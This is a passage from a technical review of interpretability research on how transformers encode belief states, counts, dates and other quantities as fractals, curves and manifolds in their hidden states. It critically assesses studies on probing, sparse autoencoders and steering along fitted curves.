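*Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) explains why this is common. Each token's update brings beliefs closer together under a suitable measure of distance, so repeated updates in random order draw them towards one fixed set. That set is usually infinite, even for a process with few conditions. Its size can be measured by covering the triangle with cells of side ε and counting the number, N(ε), that contain a belief. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) defines the set's box-counting dimension as the limit of log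 N(ε)/log(1/ε) as ε approaches zero. If each step replaced every triangle with three triangles a fifth as wide, the dimension would be log 3/log 5, or about 0.68.

In the version that Shai and colleagues used, the three smaller triangles overlap slightly, but the middle of the large triangle stays empty. After an A, the probability of condition 1 is at least 0.37, and the same holds for B and C with their conditions.

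### The fractal in a trained transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional hidden states on Mess3 sequences and recorded its hidden states for every possible input of up to ten tokens. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from each hidden state. In the last layer, the regression found a plane, and projecting the hidden states onto it reproduced the fractal, including much of its fine detail. The mean squared error in the predicted probabilities was 0.0004 before the final normalization and 0.0003 after it.

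A regression with 64 inputs can produce a desired picture by accident, so several controls tested for this. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the regression send every state to the centre of the triangle. When the regression was fitted on 20% of the data, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%, with a similar error. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, and the error fell as the model's predictions improved.

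Mess3 can't show that the model tracks more than the next token, though. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in condition 1, and the same formula relates each of the other tokens to its own condition. The next-token probabilities are therefore a shrunken copy of the belief triangle, and any accurate predictor produces the fractal in its output probabilities. The linear fit is still informative, because the logits correspond to logarithms of these probabilities, and taking logarithms bends the triangle.

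### Different beliefs, same next-token distribution

The second process in the experiment distinguishes between the two explanations. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 0 if they were equal and 1 if they differed. Suppose an observer knows the first bit and knows that the second comes next. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was, but the third will match the second if the first was 0 and be its opposite if the first was 1. The observer's two possible beliefs therefore imply the same next-token distribution but different probabilities for the tokens after that. The process has five conditions and 36 belief states, many of which have the same next-token distribution as another belief state.

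For this process, the next-token distribution is a linear projection of the belief state that discards every direction that matters only for later tokens.

Shai and colleagues found that no single layer's hidden state, including the final one, represented the belief geometry well. But when they joined the states of all layers at a position into one long vector, the regression recovered the geometry. Comparing distances between belief states with the corresponding distances in the regression's output gave an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of variation that a fit explains). Distances between next-token distributions gave an R² of only 0.31. For Mess3, both kinds of distance matched well, as expected.

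The model thus distinguishes between beliefs that share a next-token distribution, but mostly before the final layer. This is plausible because later positions can use the distinction only if earlier layers represent it, while training gives the model no reason to preserve it in the final state. Information about later tokens is therefore mostly lost, or at least no longer easy to read, before the unembedding. Different prompts still have different final states, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, but the remaining differences need not follow the belief geometry.

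The evidence is weaker here than for Mess3. The joined vector gives the regression several times as many inputs, and the comparison of distances favours beliefs because the regression was fitted to them. Trained models tend to represent beliefs linearly, but this is an empirical finding, since good prediction does not require it. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it need not store a complete belief at each position. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

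### How attention distorts the update

Bayes' rule works through a text one token at a time, because each belief depends on the one before. Attention handles all earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, calculated what a predictor could do under this restriction. It would start from the long-run probabilities π of the conditions and add a separate correction for each token seen so far:

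r = π + Σ_s [P(condition now | token s) − π]

Each correction is calculated as if its token were the only one. In Mess3, the correction for a token n steps back shrinks to (1 − 3x)^n of its original size, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other conditions.

Suppose x = 0.15 and α, the probability that a condition emits its own token, is 0.6. After A and then B, the sum gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while Bayes' rule gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). After a long run of A, the sum approaches 0.93 for condition 1, while the correct belief approaches 0.82, because the sum does not reduce the effect of each new A when earlier ones have already made condition 1 likely. The points r also form a fractal, but its shape is visibly different from that of the correct beliefs.

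Piotrowski and colleagues found this distorted fractal in one-layer transformers, in the residual stream between attention and the feedforward network. The vector that attention copied from each position pointed towards one of three corners, depending on the token at that position. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and decayed at the predicted rate. The match was closest for α between 0.2 and 0.6. The feedforward network then transformed the distorted fractal into a close approximation of the correct one.

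The theory also predicts when one attention head is not enough. If x exceeds 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections must alternate in sign from one token to the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern. Models with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely and make worse predictions, and adding a second head solved both problems.

The table shows how much of the variance in the hidden states lies along each of the three directions of largest variation.

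| x | α | After attention | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 46%, 42%, 10% | 49%, 27%, 21% |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 54%, 34%, 9% | 96%, 2%, 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 41%, 40%, 9% | 46%, 25%, 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 53%, 33%, 7% | 65%, 21%, 11% |

Three of the 64 directions account for 89 to 99% of the variance, so the states lie close to a three-dimensional flat subspace. But variance is a poor guide to which directions represent beliefs. The belief triangle has only two dimensions, and because Mess3 is symmetric, the beliefs vary equally along both. So when 96% of the variance in the final states is along one direction, most of it probably represents something else, with the beliefs in the remaining variance.

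### Processes with several parts

A text depends on many things, such as its topic, its tense and who is speaking. If a process has two independent parts, each with two conditions, with probabilities p and 1 − p for one part and q and 1 − q for the other, a model could represent its belief about them jointly or in factored form. The joint form lists the four products pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q), which lie on a curved two-dimensional surface that spans three flat dimensions. The factored form stores only p and q, whose possible values fill a flat square. Both forms contain the same information, but the joint form needs far more flat dimensions when there are many parts.

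Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether models learn the joint or the factored version. They ran five processes in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in all, so the tokens themselves did not reveal the parts. The joint beliefs vary in 242 flat dimensions and the factored ones in 10. Capturing 95% of the variance would take 135 dimensions for the joint version. In a transformer with d = 120, it took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 at the end. The parts occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger models, with up to 480 dimensions, also tended to learn the factored version.

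The trained states thus satisfy the stronger form of the claim about few dimensions, although the model could have used a curved, widely spread arrangement instead. The output layer may encourage this. When the parts are independent, the log-probability of a token is a sum of five terms, which together vary in at most 12 dimensions. A model that tracked only the next token would therefore need at most 12 dimensions in its final state. In these processes, each part's belief corresponds exactly to a distribution over its next output, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model keeps additional information about later tokens.

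In a further test, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five parts become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. The models' hidden states still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Where the noise was strong, they later expanded into more dimensions and the models' predictions improved. The researchers take this as evidence that training favours storing beliefs about each part separately, even where that isn't the best solution.

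The parts of a process can also influence each other. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the outputs of simulated agents that respond to one another. They proved that the beliefs about two such agents stay separable as long as the observer sees both agents' outputs and starts with independent beliefs. A linear readout recovered each agent's belief with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent inside the model moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to those correct for the altered belief, although this didn't work for every process they tried.

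With five agents in a ring, each receiving the previous one's output, the factored beliefs have 40 dimensions and the joint ones 59,048. The number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the trained model was within one of the factored prediction, while the joint version would have needed 124. Hiding part of the data can make the text look simpler but require a state with more dimensions. In another process, hiding one agent's outputs entangled the beliefs and raised the number of dimensions required from 8 to about 22. The trained models needed 27 directions on average, up from 16.

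### From invented processes to text

In all these experiments, researchers know the right answer because they made the process. A hidden Markov model can describe any collection of token sequences if it is allowed infinitely many conditions, so natural text has belief states in principle. But nobody can calculate them, and Shai and colleagues point out that representing them would take more dimensions than a hidden state has. A language model trained on natural text could at most hold a compressed version of them, and the small experiments don't show what that version would keep.

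Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary-looking text while pushing its hidden states along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on this text alone. A linear readout of its hidden states recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. In a control where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, the R² was 0.41, so most of the fit came from recognizing the directions and only a little from knowing the ring. The new model's average hidden states for the eight directions contained a ring in the right order, which fitted better than all 2,519 alternative orders but accounted for only 38% of the variation among those averages.

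Larger models can also infer an invented process from the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. A linear readout at the best layer recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. For most processes, R² was also high when the letters were generated with only short-range dependence, so part of the fit reflects the last few letters.

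In some of these processes, different beliefs again give the same next-token distribution. In one called Wing, conditions 1 and 3 each emit the rarer letter with probability 0.01. After emitting it, condition 1 leads to a condition that emits it with probability 0.4, while condition 3 leads to one that still emits it with probability 0.01. The beliefs could be recovered more accurately from the hidden states, this time within single layers, than from the exact next-token probabilities. Balcells and colleagues also moved hidden states along belief directions that leave the next-token distribution unchanged. The change persisted through later layers, especially when made in the second half of the network, but they did not establish whether it affects predictions of later tokens.

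These models learned from natural text, but the sequences they read in these experiments were still artificial. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief triangles in Gemma-2-9B as it read web text. There were no known beliefs to compare with, so Levinson grouped related sparse-autoencoder directions and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. Several separate features can also tile such a shape, so the main test was whether a state's position in the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples. According to the results table, none of the three randomly assembled groups passed, although the table's caption mentions one that did.

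Only one of the five groups, which seems to track grammatical person, also responded well when Levinson pushed the model from one corner of the triangle towards another. It scored 0.42, only slightly above the 0.36 for a random group, and its advantage in prediction disappeared for states inside the triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most.

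## Curves and surfaces found for single quantities in trained models

Although nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for web text, some quantities are easy to read from it, such as a date or the number of characters since the last line break. Many researchers study one such quantity at a time and record how a trained model's hidden states change with it.

### Directions and circles

Most of this work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea behind the spiky sets described earlier. Under this hypothesis, a state is a sum of a few directions, one for each concept present, each multiplied by a strength. Because few concepts are present at once, a model can use more directions than it has dimensions, provided they are nearly perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues,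 2024) proves for a simplified model of language that next-token training with gradient descent leads to linear representations.

A single direction works well for a concept that is either present or absent, but less well for the days of the week, which form a cycle. A straight line would put one pair of neighbouring days at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped related directions from sparse autoencoders and found that the states for days of the week form a circle in the right order, as do those for months. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they replaced only the circular part of one day's state with that of another day, the answers shifted towards those for the new day. This shows that the plane of the circle affects the answer,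 but it doesn't by itself show that the model uses the order of the days, because the swap would also work if the model treated the seven points as unrelated labels.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral's weekday and month states in three dimensions instead of two. The loops also rise and fall, so they look like circles only from above. The paper uses a broader form of the linear hypothesis, in which each concept has a small subspace instead of a single direction. Each concept still contributes one vector to the sum, but this vector can turn within the subspace as the concept's value changes. The path of the vector's tip is the feature manifold.

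### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed study of such a path is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width, as emails and source code often have. The task is harder for a model than for a person because the model receives tokens with no label for how many characters they contain.

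In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters. The current line has 42 and ends in "also called". The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break. In a variant of the prompt, the next word is "tin", which fits.

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width. They then averaged the hidden states after layer 2 over all tokens with the same number of characters since the last line break, for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six directions account for 95% of their variance.

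The 95% figure applies only to the averages. The state of an individual token also depends on everything else in the text. Classifiers trained to recover the count from single states had a typical error of about five characters.

Linear regression alone could have made the curve look like a straight line. It predicts the count from the states after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but a curve can also give a fit this good if it rises steadily in one direction, as a spiral staircase does.

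Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's subspace at one early layer to test whether the model uses it. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they also subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the removal, because removing a subspace can damage a prediction without showing what the subspace represented.

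### Why the curve bends

A model could give each count its own perpendicular direction, but this would take 150 dimensions. It could instead place the counts along a straight line, which takes only one dimension. But if neighbouring counts must be a distance δ apart, the ends of the line are 149δ apart, so some states must be very long. Normalization then rescales these long states, which leaves points far out in the same direction very close together.

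A bent curve can keep all points at the same length and still separate neighbours. Suppose 150 points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are then 0.042 apart. Now add a second circle in two further dimensions, around which the point moves six times as fast, and shrink the result to length 1:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 6θ, sin 6θ) / √2

Neighbouring counts are now 0.18 apart, more than four times as far as before. But the cosine similarity of counts 25 apart rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the fast circle completes a full turn between them. For counts about 12 apart, it drops from 0.87 to slightly below zero. Adding circles with other speeds can reduce the unwanted similarity.

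Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude. As two counts move apart, the similarity of their average states falls below zero and then rises again, which they call ringing. They show that ringing also appears when one takes points on a loop, each similar only to its neighbours, and compresses them into a few dimensions as accurately as possible. The best compression keeps the most important pairs of sines and cosines, as in the formula above. For the curve in Claude, such pairs explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

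Modell and colleagues argue that bending may also make later computation easier. Later layers apply linear maps to a state. If the state encodes x as a point on a straight line, a linear map can only multiply x and add a constant, but if it encodes x on the curve of powers (x, x², x³, …, x^p), a linear map can compute any polynomial in x up to degree p. A quantity with low intrinsic dimension may therefore spread over many flat dimensions because the model uses many functions of it.

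### Rotating one curve against another

To calculate how much space is left, the model has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. The hidden states at line-break tokens lie on a second curve, which represents the width of the line each token ends. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare positions on the two curves.

If the model stored the count i and the width k as single numbers, the dot product of query and key would be proportional to i × k, which grows with either number and has no peak near the end of a line. If the counts lie on a circle, a linear map can rotate them all by the same angle. The dot product is then the cosine of the angle between the rotated count and the width, which is largest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount. The four-dimensional curve above allows the same operation, with the second circle rotating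 by six times the angle of the first.

The heads' weights match this description. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have their highest cosine similarity, about 0.25, when the two numbers are equal. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transform these directions, the similarity reaches almost 1, at widths slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this structure. The rotation shifts all counts together, so one head can detect the approaching end of a line at any width.

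One head isn't precise enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Each head's output varies almost along a line, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve that spaces the values evenly. Two dimensions capture 92% of the sum's variance. Removing them raised the loss, again mainly at line breaks.

The last step is to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. At about 90% of the model's depth, the average states for these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so each state has a position in a plane whose coordinates are the remaining space i and the word length j. The line i = j separates words that fit from words that don't, so a linear readout of i − j is enough to decide. On real text, a boundary derived from the averages had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it would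 rank a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen token that isn't one 91% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues note that the model must do something more complicated for words of several tokens.

Many attention heads build the curve together, and each head in the first layer contributes an almost straight piece. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. These heads normally locate the previous line break, but some also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line lengths, it drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, which tended to be larger for pairs that drew more of these heads' attention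 away from the line break.

The curve's shape matters to the computation here because the weights of a boundary head rotate the curve, and the head would not work if the counts lay on a straight line. But the evidence covers one behaviour in one model, and the researchers recommend choosing tasks that a model does well because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms.

### The same curve in open models

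T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the character curve in models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The second column shows how often the model's top prediction at the end of a line contained a line break. The last column shows the share of variance among the average states that three directions capture.

| Model | Breaks predicted | Best layer | R² for the count | Variance in three directions |
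|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Every model except GPT-2 has a smooth curve with its points in the right order. The curve is clearest in later layers than it is in Claude, and never in the first two layers. It lies almost entirely within a three-dimensional subspace. GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7% of the breaks, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410m, which suggests that the training text matters more than model size.

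T-Tech used only one line width, which weakens the comparison. The number of characters so far and the number remaining always add up to about 150, so the curve could represent either. The single width may also explain why fewer directions are enough. In the stronger models, the angle along the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width, but testing whether the turn adapts to the width would require a second width. The study also did not change any hidden states to test whether the predictions changed too.

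In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the hidden states for each value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages.

| Quantity | Number of values | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 11 | 1 |
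| Column in a table | 9 | 1 |
| Row in a table | 15 | 1–4 |
| Indentation of Python code | 6 | 2–3 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 9 | 4–5 |

Number size is as naturally ordered as a character count, but the plots showed no clear order by size. A linear readout could still partly predict it.

The good results in the table are less secure than they appear. For brackets in Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 points in a different direction from the averages for depths 2 to 10, which are nearly identical. One outlier and a tight cluster always give a single dominant component, whether or not the values form a curve. The classifiers for bracket depth were also right for at least 99% of training tokens but only 53 to 57% of new ones.

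Bassi and Tomar suggest that simple curves appear when the token itself determines the value, as they say it does for brackets and columns. But both brackets in "((" are the same token at different depths, so the model has to use the preceding text to work out the depth. They also tested how well a classifier could read indentation from the states of Gemma-2-2B. Its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.43 when they swapped the three main directions between tokens with different values, and swapping random directions had no effect. This doesn't show that the model's own predictions depend on those directions, because the experiment measured the classifier's accuracy.

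### What distance along a curve means

Modell and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, dates twice as far apart in the year have states twice as far apart along a loop. The first assumption is that each value of the concept (here, each date) corresponds to exactly one vector of length 1, which changes continuously with the value. The set of vectors then has the same topology as the set of values, so a yearly cycle gives a closed loop. The second assumption is that if two nearby values are a distance s apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(s²), where g is a smooth function that decreases from 1 as s grows from zero.

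The proof starts from small steps. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

where cos(u, v) is their cosine similarity. For small s, the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)s², so ‖u − v‖ is about √(−2g′(0)) times s. Every small step along the curve therefore has the same proportion to the corresponding step between values. Adding up the steps gives

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length between the values

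Straight-line distances between far-apart points don't have to follow this rule, because the curve can bend back towards itself.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 Small. The years lie along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but consecutive years are farther apart later in the century. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. For dates of the year, a circular scale gave a correlation of 0.97, and for colours the match was weaker. These last two tests used embeddings from a model built for text search and comparison, not the hidden states of a model predicting tokens.

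The result about years is weaker than a correlation of 0.99 suggests, because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one failed. Any curve with two ends matches some scale perfectly, because length along the curve can serve as the scale. The result is interesting because such a simple formula was enough. The theory also depends on cosine similarities, which can change with the choice of coordinates.

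### Testing shapes chosen in advance

Instead of plotting the states and judging their shape by eye, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared several candidate shapes with the same data. For each candidate, they wrote down the distance d(y_i, y_j) that two values should have, for example along a line or across a circle. They then looked for the linear map M to three dimensions that comes closest to producing these distances between the states x_i, by minimizing

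Σ (‖M(x_i − x_j)‖² − d(y_i, y_j)²)²

The candidates were lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters, with logarithmic versions of some. The researchers computed the score on prompts they had not used to fit the map.

The prompts described three people and asked which one fitted a description. For dates, a circle usually fitted best, and for durations, a line with logarithmic spacing. The best shape was mostly the same across model families and for sizes up to 70 billion parameters, but it depended on the question. With the same sentences about birthdays, the last token's states fitted a circle for a question about order and clusters for a question about who was born in a certain season. The logarithmic spacing may come partly from the prompts, whose durations were already spaced roughly logarithmically.

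Several shapes often had similar scores, and the researchers had to resample repeatedly to identify the best one for each task. A good fit also doesn't prove that the states have that shape. If the states for the seven weekdays span six dimensions, a linear map can send them to any seven points in a plane, including points on a perfect circle with the days in the wrong order. Testing on new prompts guards against this only if the prompts contain values that weren't used in the fitting. The candidate shapes did fit the states far better with the true labels than with randomized ones, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the fits.

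Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the date's hidden state at the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Noise in only two of the fitted dimensions reduced answer accuracy, while noise in fewer than 100 random dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore relies on information in the fitted dimensions, but noise in any directions that carry the date would reduce accuracy similarly, whatever shape the dates form there.

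### Why sparse autoencoders break curves into pieces

All these methods need a quantity with known values. Sparse autoencoders don't, so they are a natural way to look for new curves, but they tend to split a single curve among many directions.

A sparse autoencoder can split a circle among many directions, each active on one stretch of it, so that each direction can look like a separate concept. The autoencoder rebuilds each state by adding directions with positive weights, and the standard design penalizes the sum of the weights. Four directions (right, up, left and down) are enough to rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1. Halfway between right and up, both weights are 0.71, and their sum is 1.41. Twelve evenly spaced directions also rebuild the circle perfectly, but the sum halfway between two neighbours is only 1.04, so the larger set has a lower average penalty. Other designs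 limit how many directions can be active. If the limit were one, the largest error would be 0.71 with four directions and 0.26 with twelve, so splitting the circle also reduces the error in these designs.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested five sparse autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Reconstruction of a curve kept improving as partly redundant directions were added, well beyond the small fixed number that would ideally span its subspace. Some directions for years covered a decade, while others tracked the last digit and were active every ten years. *Projecting Assumptions* likewise argues that each design assumes a certain geometry and can miss concepts that don't match it.

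The splitting doesn't always continue as the dictionary grows. Gurnee and colleagues found ten directions for the character count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters. Dictionaries of three sizes gave very similar ranges, although some directions also depended on the line width.

To group the directions, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which ones are active together. The angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether they belong together, since directions that span the same plane can be perpendicular. They instead fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets. It assigns each pair of directions a coupling that accounts for how often each is active and for indirect links through other directions. A strong positive coupling means that the two tend to be active together. A strong negative one means that they tend to exclude each other, as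 directions for distant stretches of one curve should. Either suggests that the two belong to the same group.

This method recovered known groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But the researchers compared it with other ways of grouping using only three directions for each of three concepts. They describe such regrouping as a workaround until better tools exist, partly because many directions respond to several things at once.

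Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids the dictionary and fits the curve directly from labelled examples. The method describes the curve for a value z as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_n f_n(z)

The method first searches for the functions f₁ to f_n that a linear readout of the hidden states predicts best. A second regression then finds the directions u₁ to u_n along which the states change with these functions. For a perfect weekday circle, the sine and cosine of the day's angle would be enough.

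Modell applied this to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. Functions that roughly pick out single decades could be read from the hidden states with an R² of 0.34 to 0.44. Many of the functions for places matched individual US states. Adding points of the time curve to hidden states shifted the release years the model gave, so the curve might be useful for steering.

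The method assumes that the value is independent of everything else in the text. Otherwise, the average state for a given year also reflects whatever else is typical of that year. Songs from 1965 and 2015 differ in artist and genre as well as date, so part of the time curve could represent musical style. The same problem affects other methods that average states for each value. Gurnee and colleagues reduced it by wrapping prose at many widths, so that the same word appeared at different positions in the line.

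### From many small manifolds to one

If each concept contributes its own curve, a hidden state is a sum of points from several curves. Bhalla and colleagues write this as

x = Σ f_i(m_i)

where m_i is a point on the manifold of concept i, f_i places it in hidden-state space, and the sum covers only the concepts present. They use this as a working model without claiming that real networks follow it.

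Sums of points on such curves can themselves form a manifold. Suppose that every prompt contains a weekday and a month, and that their loops lie in separate planes. Each pair of values then has its own state, and interpolating between the states gives the two-dimensional surface of a torus. In general, the dimensions add up, so 20 curves that are always present and don't interfere would form a 20-dimensional manifold. Some estimates of the dimension of hidden states are similar, but this is weak evidence that the states are built this way, because the estimates depend so much on the sample.

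If the curves share dimensions, different combinations of values can produce the same sum. For example, adding points on two circles with radii 1 and 0.5 in the same plane gives a flat ring, and nearly every point in the ring comes from two different pairs of values. Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, but curves in many dimensions can overlap slightly without merging distinct states.

Real text breaks the other condition, since most sentences don't mention a weekday. Different combinations of concepts then give pieces of different dimensions. Concepts can also vary in strength. A loop that doesn't lie in a plane through the origin sweeps out a cone as its strength falls to zero, and the tip of the cone is not smooth. Individual features can therefore form small manifolds even when the full set of states is not a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" "partly convention"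 and "partly hope".

Studies that choose the quantity in advance leave this larger question open. They mostly cover quantities with known values and an obvious order, such as dates and counts, and their prompts often vary little else. Sarcasm, for example, has no agreed scale, so a researcher wouldn't know which states to average. Averaging also removes the variation among states with the same value. If the states for each day of the week formed two distant clusters, such as one for formal text and one for informal text, the seven averages could still lie on a perfect circle with no states near it.

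A reasonable guess about which quantity a model represents can be wrong, even for counting. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for a mixture of the current position and the line width, and made little progress until the directions in their dictionary indicated two separate counts. Their six-dimensional subspace is a small part of the hidden state, and none of these studies measures how much of a typical state the known curves together account for.

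## Moving hidden states along curves and straight lines

Most tests of the weekday circle and the character curve replace the hidden state for one value with the state for another. Moving the state gradually is a stricter test, because the result depends on the path between the two states. If the curve's shape matters, the predictions should change in an orderly way when the state moves along the curve, but not when it cuts across.

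### Adding a fixed vector

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to the hidden state for every prompt. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives the formula

h_new = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is its strength. The remaining layers then run as usual from the changed state. A common choice of v is the average state for one set of prompts minus the average for another. As α grows, the state moves along a straight line.

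Suppose the weekday states are evenly spaced in order on a circle of radius 1, and each day's logit is five times the dot product of the current state with that day's position. If we move the state from Monday to Thursday along the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday have a probability of 48% each at the halfway point. The midpoint of the straight line is only 0.22 from the centre, so Tuesday and Wednesday have 29% each there, and the other five days share 42%.

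In this example, the straight path still passes through the days in the right order, but the prediction is less certain. A straight path can skip days only if the curve bends through more dimensions. If each day had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, the line from Monday to Thursday would come no nearer to Tuesday than to Saturday, and the most likely day would change directly from Monday to Thursday. Real weekday loops are somewhere between these two cases.

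### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the work took place at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. The four tasks ask for weekdays, months, letters or ages, with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers recorded the last token's state at layer 28 of 32 and fitted a curve in three steps:

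1. They reduced the states to the 64 directions in which they vary most.
2. They averaged the states of all prompts with the same answer, such as "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday".
3. They drew a smooth curve exactly through these averages, closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. They averaged these lists for each answer and took the square root of each averaged probability before fitting the curve. The straight-line distance between the square roots of two distributions, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

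Distances along the hidden-state curve and the output curve had correlations of 0.89 to 0.999, depending on the task. Straight-line distances between states had correlations of only 0.36 to 0.89 with distances along the output curve. These results are weaker evidence for a shared shape than they seem. Length along any curve grows with the number of steps, so distances along two curves with roughly even spacing correlate well even if the curves bend differently. The second comparison also mixes straight-line distances between states with curved distances between outputs. These two kinds of distance can differ greatly even for the outputs alone. For example, the output for age 20 barely overlaps with the output for 50 or 80, so its straight-line distance to each is close to 1, although 80 is much farther along the curve. A fairer test would use straight-line distances for both states and outputs.

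The steering experiment is more direct. For up to 50 pairs of values per task, the researchers replaced the last token's hidden state with each of 50 points along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve, but jumped between values that aren't neighbours along the straight line. In the demonstration accompanying Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, some tokens predicted on the straight path aren't days of the week.

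Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance −log Σ √(p_i q_i) from each output p to the nearest point q on the output curve, then added up the 50 distances for each path. On average, the total was 2.8 times smaller for the curved path than for the straight one.

They also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 points along the output curve and searched for a path of hidden states that would produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line and moved towards the curve of natural states. It could have ended far from that curve, because many different states give nearly the same output. In the last two columns of the table, a score of 1 would mean that a path lies exactly on the curve of natural states.

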